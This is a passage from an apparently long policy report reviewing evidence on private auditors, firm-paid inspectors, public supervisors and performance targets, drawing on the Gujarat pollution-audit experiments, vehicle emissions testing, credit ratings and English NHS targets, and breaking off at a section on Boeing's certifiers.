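The experiment cannot show how much each part of the treatment contributed, because testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. The results fit the model in which assignment lowers the detection rate needed to keep an auditor honest, but they do not isolate the effect of assignment.

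The timing offers some evidence about the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump at the comparison plants. But all the auditors in the scheme became eligible for bonuses at once, and the researchers had also just shown them how accurate their first-year readings were, so some may have responded to learning that the checks could catch them.

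The evidence that back-checks mattered on their own is weaker. After colleges back-checked a plant that hired its own auditor, that auditor's firm began reporting more accurately at such plants. This counts against the prediction that back-checks do little when the client chooses the auditor. However, the researchers had picked many of these plants because their auditors also worked under the new rules, where they had learned the possible consequences of a back-check.

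Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals, where higher wages reduced corrupt purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also expected back-checks to have little effect without assignment, and assignment to have little effect if the fee did not cover the tests. This reasoning is plausible but theoretical, so a government that adopts only part of the package cannot be sure how well it will work.

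### More inspections, chosen at random

If private auditors are unreliable, a government might send more of its own inspectors instead. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) by doubling the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The board also had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Extreme violators were the plants the board punished severely, so an extra visit to an ordinary plant probably posed little threat. A general shortage of sanctions is a less convincing explanation, because the board had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the audit experiment's sample in the year before that experiment.

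When the board could choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated that the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. The simulation behind this estimate assumes that the board was trying to cut pollution as much as it could, so the estimate cannot rule out that inspectors spared a few favoured plants. The finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators does not depend on this assumption.

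Tirole's model gave a reason to bind corruptible overseers with rigid rules, and this experiment gives an idea of what those rules sacrifice. Inspectors knew something about where the pollution was, and a rule that sent them to random plants wasted that knowledge. But the study's model implied that the board's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Random assignment helped with auditors, but random inspection did little. Every plant in the audit scheme was due an audit anyway, so assigning auditors at random only stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one. In the inspection experiment, random selection decided which plants the scarce inspectors visited. A regulator could sensibly send inspectors to the plants it suspects of violations and still pick each inspector at random.

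### What Gujarat did next

The experiment led the board to change its audit rules on 23 January 2015, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the research. The new guidelines called for random assignment of auditors and a second check on their work. 3ie does not mention central payment or bonuses for accuracy in its account of the reform. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020).

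*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. The auditors' air readings did not match those in the board's inspection reports or from continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The state government replied that its legal limits applied to concentrations, not totals. The units included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the textile plants in the experiment, and CAG did not investigate whether dishonesty or poor technique caused the mismatches. The review gives reason to doubt that random assignment was enough to make the reports reliable, but it does not show that random assignment failed.

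The board also had fewer people to act on what the auditors found. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. The number of pollution permits the board had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020.

Under a 2017 order, the pollution control board in Odisha, in eastern India, picks auditors at random and pays them itself (Odisha State Pollution Control Board, 2017). But it exempts a middle category of polluting industries from routine inspection if they submit such an audit. In Gujarat, the audits ran alongside public inspections, so Odisha relies more heavily on its auditors than the experiment did.

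### How far the results travel

Gujarat suited this kind of experiment well because it had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, and more firms wanted the work than the researchers could use. A regulator cannot randomly assign auditors in the same way in an industry with three large companies and a handful of qualified experts, which is a problem for proposals to assign auditors to AI developers. An auditor may also need months to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may make sense in such cases, although longer assignments give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly.

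The back-checks also depended on cheap, objective measurements. A second team could sample the same pipe and expect roughly the same result. If two engineers disagree about whether a new aircraft control system is safe, a third can offer another opinion, but there may be no measurement that settles the question. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker could then reward auditors for guessing what the back-checker will think. Scoring auditors on rare disasters would be even harder, since a careless auditor might go a whole career without one.

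Both experiments took place in one state, where the regulator sometimes imposed severe penalties. The audit experiment ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The experiment also compared two ways of running private audits, so its results don't show whether Gujarat would have done better to spend the same money on public inspectors who chose their own targets.

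## Statistical studies of inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Experiments like Gujarat's are rare, so most of the evidence on firm-paid certifiers comes from the records of ordinary inspections.

### Detecting leniency in the records

Suppose one garage passes 95% of cars and another passes 85%. The first may be lenient, or it may serve a neighbourhood with newer cars. Adjusting for age, mileage and model removes part of the difference, but careful owners may also prefer certain garages, and no database records how well people look after their cars.

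Researchers avoid this problem by studying cases where something about the overseer changes but what it inspects stays the same. If two agencies take turns supervising the same bank, their verdicts should be similar. If an overseer becomes more generous when its clients start paying, while a rival whose fees stay the same does not, the payment is a likely cause. A new garage opening nearby does not affect a car's emissions, so if an existing garage then starts passing more of the same cars, it has probably changed how it tests them.

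Any of these comparisons can mislead. Two agencies may disagree without either being biased, a change in who pays may coincide with a change in management, and garages tend to open where business is growing. The comparisons also require many similar inspections, so the best studies concern cars, supplier factories and bonds rather than nuclear reactors.

### How many cars should have failed

California's private garages seem to have passed about half the cars that should have failed. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) compared the garages' results with roadside tests that state officials ran on about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year. The roadside result had no consequences for the driver. About 40% of cars failed the state's tests, compared with about 20% of similar cars tested at garages.

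Some owners may have repaired their cars just before the official test, which would lower the garages' failure rate without any dishonesty. However, the gap vanished for late-model cars tested at new-car dealers, where a warranty covered emissions repairs. This is consistent with inspectors elsewhere passing cars to spare customers a repair bill, although owners with a warranty also had less reason to pay for repairs in advance. Hubbard also found that chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did, and that garages with many inspectors were stricter. He reasoned that a mechanic in a large workshop gets a smaller share of the benefit from keeping a customer happy.

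In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001), Hubbard estimated that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue, not counting lost repair work. Customers responded to a garage's overall failure rate even though regulators did not publish those rates, presumably because drivers talk to each other. Publishing overseers' pass rates is a common proposal for making them accountable, but it could also help clients find the lenient ones.

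A similar gap persists among California's older cars. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026), about 4% of eight-year-old cars failed their first official test in 2024 and 2025, and about 5% failed a roadside test. Among 25-year-old cars, 15% failed the official test and 34% failed at the roadside. The bureau warns that fraud and incompetence may explain only part of this, because drivers can refuse the roadside test, its procedure is shorter, and owners sometimes repair a car before the official one. But the station does appear to matter, since cars certified by stations that had lost their licences, at least temporarily, failed at the roadside more often than cars from stations in good standing.

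Pierce and Snyder (2012) found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when cars in New York were sorted by emissions reading, their number dropped abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed too soon for legitimate repairs to explain it. Garages have some discretion in how they run the test, and they seem to have used it to offset much of the new rule's effect.

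In Mexico City, an estimated 9.6% of car owners paid bribes of about $20 to get around the emissions test, according to *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015). Because the bribes were unrecorded, Oliva developed a statistical test to find centres where cheating was rare, used their results to predict each car's chance of passing honestly, and then estimated how much cheating would explain the results at the other centres. Her estimate is too low if the supposedly clean centres also cheated a little. New York's garages mostly wanted drivers' future business, so banning them from repair work might weaken their motive for leniency, but it would not stop technicians from taking bribes.

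### What a rival does to an inspector

If garages are lenient because they fear losing customers, they should be more lenient when customers can go to another garage. The size of this effect varies greatly between studies.

| Place | Change in competition | Pass rate without the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Hubbard) | At least one rival in the same nine-digit postcode | 78.4% | 1.8 percentage points |
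| New York (Bennett and colleagues) | One more garage within 0.2 miles | 93% on average | Less than 0.1 points |
| Chile (Barahona and colleagues) | A new firm enters the local market | 90% for the emissions test | 5 points for emissions, nearly 10 for the whole inspection |

The New York study covers 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, that is about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. To show that competition caused this small difference, Bennett and colleagues used a quirk in the rules. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the computer then needs time on the road to finish its self-checks. The rules allowed two unfinished checks in cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. An extra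 rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars.

Two other patterns fit this explanation. Competition had no detectable effect on inspections of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones did; they need customers quickly and cannot offer discounts because the state fixes the price.

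The comparison with garages that test only their own fleets is less reassuring. The pass rate at these garages fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbouring garage, even though they have no outside customers to compete for. That is a much larger change than the one Bennett and colleagues attribute to competition. Something else about areas with many garages must affect fleet vehicles, and it might affect ordinary cars too, though it would be unlikely to affect only those built before 2001.

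Chile provides stronger evidence because the government decides when a new station may open. Barahona and colleagues studied 13 local markets where the government let in another firm, using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. They compared the same car at the same station before and after the rival arrived, and found that emissions failures halved. Failures began to fall about six months before the rival opened, possibly because the existing station wanted a reputation for easy passes before it faced competition.

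Chilean stations may not repair cars or sell parts, so they competed for little more than the inspection fee. They also may not advertise. They may charge less than the agreed price, but the ministry says none ever has. Government agents visited stations unannounced every week and rotated regularly to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff. By 2015, most stations were sending their results to the ministry in real time.

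Two competing stations would both earn more if both stayed honest than if both were lenient. They split the same drivers either way, so if an inspection's price is *p* and misreporting carries an expected penalty of *c*, each earns *p*/2 when both are honest and (*p* − *c*)/2 when both are lenient. But a station that stays strict while its rival is lenient loses customers. Most of the increase in pass rates came with the second firm, and further entrants added little. This probably explains the small effects in California and New York, where most garages already had rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found almost no effect.

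The size of the Chilean effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's own long-term trend. The study also finds that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a rival entered. That is hard to believe, because only about one old car in twenty had a different emissions result and vehicles are only one source of these particles. The pollution estimate is also imprecise, and the effect fades after two years. The study finds no increase in accidents.

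Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each town a single testing operator, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. Their data can show that monopolists were stricter, but not that they failed the right cars. Their estimates still suggest that a flawed programme is better than none. They calculate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher with Chile's existing stations than they would be with honest monopolies, and that abolishing the tests would widen the gap to 56%.

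### Auditors in supplier factories

Companies that buy from factories abroad often require audits against a code of conduct, which covers matters such as working hours and safety. Either the buyer or the factory may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares the two arrangements directly, using nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers.

Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Auditors also recorded fewer when their team had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

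The finding about payment is consistent with inspectors feeling pressure to get reappointed, but factories that expect a clean report may also be more willing to pay for one. Buyers that pay for inspections have a stake in the result too, since a buyer that needs the goods by Christmas may not welcome a report that would force it to drop the factory.

Repeat visits are harder still to interpret. Auditors may report fewer faults because they have grown friendly with the managers, or because the factory has fixed the problems they found last time. Back-checks would help to separate these explanations. The study is evidence against the idea that familiarity mainly makes auditors better at finding faults, unless the factories improved faster than the auditors did.

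An auditor who does not know what a blocked fire exit looks like on a floor plan will miss it regardless of who pays her. Paying auditors from a neutral fund without training them better would therefore leave such violations unreported.

### Bond ratings

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay the agencies that issue these ratings, but the large American agencies switched to charging the borrowers. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the companies it rated.

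Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's as the benchmark and calculated

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's) after 1974 − (S&P − Moody's) before 1974.

A recession would lower both agencies' grades, so subtracting Moody's ratings from S&P's keeps it from distorting the estimate. If S&P had been half a grade below Moody's before the switch and level with it afterwards, the estimated effect would be half a grade.

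S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging borrowers. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from rating generously, either because it could expect higher fees or because the borrower's credit was weak. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds as well. But S&P switched only once, and we cannot tell from the change which agency's earlier ratings were right. Moody's ratings may have been accurate all along, and S&P may have been too harsh on the same borrowers who later paid it.

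Ratings can be checked against defaults. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer relationships with their agency had better ratings than similar companies, yet were no less likely to default. Investors seemed to notice, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Long relationships may not fully explain the generous ratings, because companies also have good reason to stay with an agency that already rates them generously, but investors would have an inflated rating in either case.

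Competition also seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the arrival of a third agency. Bennett and colleagues summarise the result as higher ratings that were less informative to investors. After the 2007 crisis, Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company had encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it listed on the stock exchange. Their testimony helps to explain the statistical pattern, although they had reasons to blame their managers.

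The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having borrowers pay for ratings, pointing out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the ratings had some value, but not that they were free of inflation, because an agency that graded every bond two steps too high could still rank them correctly. A correct ranking is enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but a bank also needs accurate grades to decide how much capital to hold against losses.

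Returning to investor-paid ratings would not remove the bias either, because an investor who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client investor's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were more likely to scrutinise the result.

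### Public supervisors at the same banks

None of this shows that a public employee would do better. American banking allows an unusually clean comparison, but between two public overseers rather than a public and a private one. A state agency and a federal agency share oversight of each state-chartered bank, and the law requires them to alternate examinations of some banks at fixed intervals. The bank cannot choose which agency examines it next, and both agencies apply the same rules.

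Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank. The sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when federal supervisors were in charge.

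Tougher supervision is not always better, since a needless downgrade can stop a sound bank from lending. But where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government assistance, so at least some of the leniency was probably a mistake.

The reason for the gap is less clear. In a 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The published article attributes the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. It found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job in banking. Whether concern for the local economy counts as capture depends on which public the supervisor serves. A state official who goes easy on a struggling bank may save local jobs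 and loans, and the bank benefits even if it never tried to influence the official, but a national insurance fund bears most of the cost if the bank later fails.

Federal supervisors have also had failures. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators partly blamed poor coordination between two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

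### Jobs on the other side

Public overseers do not depend on a firm's fees, but they may want to work for it one day. Tirole's example of defence contractors hiring the officials they have dealt with suggests that this prospect should make officials lenient. It could also make them strict, if firms want to hire people who have shown they can build a case.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to fit the second account. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the SEC had generally enforced the law more aggressively while at the SEC. Patent examiners fit the first account. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted more patents to the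 firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Their leniency towards firms that never hired them is harder to explain by examiners simply joining firms whose inventions they admired.

An SEC lawyer who wins in court publicly shows future employers how good she is, whereas a patent examiner who refuses a weak application gets little attention outside the firm she has annoyed. Safety inspection is probably more like patent examination, since a fault caught early rarely makes the news. Public employment is therefore not enough to prevent capture. A ban on moving to industry would remove the examiner's reason to please future employers, but it could have a drawback, since SEC lawyers would no longer have a reason to impress them.

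## Statistical studies of performance targets

Much of the evidence on performance targets comes from the English health service in the 2000s. Hospitals are not a dangerous industry in the usual sense, but the government set the same targets for hundreds of them at once and punished those that missed them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar services with much weaker penalties, so researchers could compare England with them.

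### Targets and terror

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, but in the early 1990s some waited over two years for a planned operation. From 2001 the government in England gave each hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended on a few key targets and a longer list of lesser ones. Managers could lose their jobs if their trust was rated badly and got more freedom if it was rated well. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet production planning.

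In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Nurses at one of these hospitals asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

Publicly shaming poor performers may have mattered more than measuring their performance. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a report on the quality of some hospitals, sent private reports to the managers of others, and gave a third group no report. Hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in the other two groups. They neither gained nor lost patients as a result, but managers of the poor performers worried about their hospitals'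 reputations.

### What a met target can hide

When a trust reports that it has met its targets, Bevan and Hood argue, the government cannot tell which of four things has happened:

1. All is well, in the work the targets cover and in the rest.
2. The measured work is good because the trust has neglected something else, as the multitask model predicts. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a consequence.
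3. The figures look fine, but staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many places stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.
4. The trust missed the target and hid the failure in the data. National auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, although some of the staff responsible were junior and following a faulty procedure.

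A back-check could expose the fourth case, but it would not help with the second, where every recorded figure may be true.

The government made few checks on the performance data, although much of it came from the trusts being rated. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood pointed out that a suspicious observer might think ministers preferred not to check, since good figures suited them too. They also feared that gaming would spread, because managers would notice that someone who honestly reported a missed target might lose her job while a less scrupulous neighbour earned three stars.

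### The eight-minute ambulance

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The government said meeting this target could save as many as 1,800 people a year from fatal heart attacks.

In 2000–01, before the star ratings covered ambulance services, three of 32 English services reported meeting the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one service reached 75% of those within eight minutes in any of these years. The worst service's figure for such calls fell from 35% to 27%.

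Some of the gaming is visible in the recorded times. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls answered at each successive second should fall unevenly but without a sudden drop. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS, found that some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Its statisticians used the calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number in the following minute. Where they saw a clear break at eight minutes, the actual number usually fell outside the predicted range. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" late responses to make them look punctual. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but this was due to poor record-keeping, as staff had entered many times by hand to the nearest minute.

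The commission estimated that the most blatant corrections had improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20% since 1999. These corrections therefore don't account for most of the gain. But a service could also improve its figures by choosing which calls to count or when to start the clock, and neither would produce a spike.

Ambulance services decided for themselves which calls counted as category A, and the proportion of emergency calls they put in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Suppose a service reaches 65 of 100 category A calls in time. If it later downgrades 14 of the 35 late ones, its success rate rises from 65% to 76% (65 of 86), although response times haven't changed. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues did this, but the commission found hard evidence of it only once.

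In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward at one service, a government audit found inaccurate response times at six of the 31 services. Some had started the clock late, and some had reclassified calls afterwards to suit the response time. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, long after the commission had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

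The other UK nations adopted the same eight-minute target without the star ratings.

| Nation | Response to missed targets | Category A calls reached within eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| England | Public star rating, with managers' jobs at risk | 75% or more on average from 2003 |
| Wales | The government lowered the target to 65%, then 60% | Under 60% on average |
| Scotland | Little public reporting | Under 60% on average |
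| Northern Ireland | Little public reporting | 51% in 2005–06 |

Bevan and Hamblin concluded that English ambulance services outperformed Welsh ones because poor results threatened their reputations. Altered response times alone cannot explain so large a gap, and Wales spent more per head than rural English services that performed better. Wales is the fairest comparison because Scotland and Northern Ireland gave their services several more years to reach the target. Even so, the comparison shows only that English services reported arriving sooner. Nobody had shown that the promised lives were saved, and a response that took 8 minutes and 1 second counted as a failure even if the crew revived the patient.

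### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

Hospital waiting times provide stronger evidence that targets can bring real improvement. The official figures are unreliable because Scotland excluded some patients, including those who had deferred treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002, the excluded patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. The published figures suggested that almost nobody in Scotland waited more than a year, but adding the excluded patients showed that many did.

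In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used the published Scottish list, a fuller version of it, and hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge performance. They subtracted the change in waiting times in Scotland from the change in England. All three sources showed that waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The proportion of patients waiting over six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England. Relative to 1997 levels, the policy cut waits of over six months by about 20% and waits of over a year by about 60%.

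England may have been raising health spending faster at the time, but adjusting for spending or staff numbers made the estimates smaller without removing the effect. The improvement in England was also less obvious in the discharge records than in the official list, possibly because waiting times on the official list were restarted or paused for patients who deferred.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, a second paper by Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), looked for harmful side effects. The policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Hospitals did not discharge patients sooner or admit fewer emergencies, and death rates did not worsen. Hospitals did manipulate the list to some extent, by suspending patients or removing them altogether. Suspensions cannot explain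 the 13-day fall, because discharge records count all the time from the decision to admit a patient, including any suspension. Removals might explain a little of it, since a patient who never enters hospital has no discharge record.

These records would also not show a delay before the decision to admit. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) reports research by Marques and colleagues on English hospitals in a slightly later period, between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but the total time patients spent waiting for hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. By then hospitals may have already made the easy improvements, so the easiest thing left to change was the definition of a wait.

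There is also some evidence against the finding that quality was maintained. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, describes a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with more readmissions, perhaps because hospitals sent some patients home too early. This association is weaker evidence than the comparison with Scotland, but Propper and colleagues measured outcomes by death rates, which would miss many premature discharges.

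A newer study examined the target that 92% of patients should wait no more than 18 weeks for planned treatment. It found a threshold effect, according to BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off*. The researchers suggest that hospitals near the target probably acted to meet it, while those far below saw no point in trying. The effect disappeared in the first two years of the pandemic, when most hospitals had no chance of meeting the target. The researchers did not study motives, but their explanation fits the incentives, because a hospital gained nothing by treating a patient who had already waited 19 weeks.

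### Four hours in the emergency department

English emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Doctors and inspectors described many ways hospitals coped. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them in time. One trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a related target for finding patients a bed.

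Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2007) looked for such side effects in data from all 155 hospitals between 2003 and 2006. It found that waiting times had improved dramatically, and found no evidence that hospitals had neglected other work or gamed the figures in the ways critics predicted. The stories could still be true if these tactics were too rare or too brief to affect a hospital's overall results.

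Patient surveys support a middle position, that waits became shorter but hospitals overstated their performance. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said so. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the gap may not all be due to fraud. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, and hospital managers could not have produced that rise by altering their own records.

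The best evidence on whether the four-hour target helped patients comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019). They found a very large spike in departures just before four hours, much like the one in the ambulance data. They had no records from before the target, so they estimated how long patients would have waited without it and then examined the outcomes of those whose waits had changed.

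The target cut these patients' waits by an average of 21 minutes. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to order more tests and admit more people to the wards. The extra patients received so little treatment there that many admissions seem to have been made to end the measured wait, and they raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet mortality among the affected patients was 14% lower after 30 days and 3% lower after a year.

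Gruber and colleagues then asked whether the faster care or the extra admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on how severe patients' conditions were, and the fall in deaths also varied with severity. Crowding on the wards changed how many extra patients doctors admitted but had little effect on waits, and deaths fell by about the same amount however crowded the wards were. This suggests that faster care saved the lives. This conclusion assumes that staff did not hurry healthier patients through first. Patients' recorded characteristics support that assumption, although doctors can see things that the records leave out.

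A spike at a threshold can therefore have very different causes. The spike in the ambulance data came from staff rewriting the times, whereas in emergency departments many patients really did leave sooner.

### Pollution on the days nobody measures

Polluters and local officials can also game a target by cutting pollution on the days it is measured. Many American monitoring sites sample airborne particles only once every six days, on a schedule that the authorities publish in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The average difference was under 2%, but it was larger when an area was at risk of breaking federal limits. Weekly traffic patterns cannot explain the difference, because the six-day schedule falls on every day of the week in turn.

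Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the pattern. The monitors accurately measured days that were cleaner than unmonitored ones.

Local officials in China had targets for air quality, and the reported readings were suspect. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found that about half of the cities they studied reported suspiciously few days just over the limit for a "blue-sky day". The national government later installed monitors that sent their data directly to Beijing. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and after each city switched to these monitors, and found that reported concentrations of coarse particles jumped by 35% and stayed higher. Because cities switched on different dates, weather or changes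 in industry are unlikely to explain the jump. Poor equipment may have contributed, but random faults would have produced readings that were too high as well as too low.

### Deadlines for the regulator

Governments set targets for regulators as well. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines. Faster review was a reasonable aim, because delays keep good drugs from patients who need them.

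Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals were concentrated in the weeks before the review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had about five times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, though this estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. They were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning after approval.

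FDA staff disputed the result, saying that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the association was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion, and a larger analysis they published in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. One explanation is that reviewers hurry to meet the deadline. Another is that drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review, so they tend to reach the deadline and would have caused safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. Neither study compares the safety problems with the benefit to patients who got effective drugs sooner.

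### When targets help

The English targets worked best where they measured something close to what patients needed. A long wait in an emergency department is harmful in itself, so even staff who cared only about meeting the target did some good. Ambulance response times are less directly tied to patients' needs, and Bevan and Hamblin wanted services to report how often their crews restarted a patient's heart as well. If response times improved but that figure did not, it would be worth checking how the service had achieved the improvement.

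Measuring final outcomes can also carry risks. New York State began publishing death rates after heart surgery in 1989, and within a few years it had the lowest risk-adjusted rate in the country. But critics found that such reports gave surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. Deaths are also so rare that one more can greatly change a surgeon's rate for the year.

It also helps if the organisation under pressure does not produce the data. Discharge records, patient surveys, satellites and automatic monitors all showed worse performance than the official figures. These sources may become less useful once rewards depend on them. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A retrospective analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if he had known about the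 monitoring at the time, he would probably have kept his killings below the level that triggered an alarm.

For this reason Bevan and Hood recommend leaving some uncertainty about when and how checks take place, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. A regulator could publish the rules of a random draw in advance but keep the dates secret, which would remove the advantage that a six-day monitoring calendar gives polluters. Bevan and Hood also recommend visits in person, because staff often tell inspectors things that don't appear in returns to the ministry.

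Gentler penalties would also reduce gaming, but the improvement would probably be lost too. Wales had the same ambulance target with little penalty for missing it, and its service kept missing it. Bevan and Hamblin concluded that people take a target seriously only if they have reason to game it, so a government that wants results should pay for the checks from the start.

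## Inquiries into failed safety certification

Official inquiries often show what the people involved knew, which pass rates and waiting times rarely do. The four cases here concern an airliner, the cladding on a tower block, a dam and a breast implant, each of which killed or injured people after an overseer had approved it.

### Certifiers on Boeing's payroll

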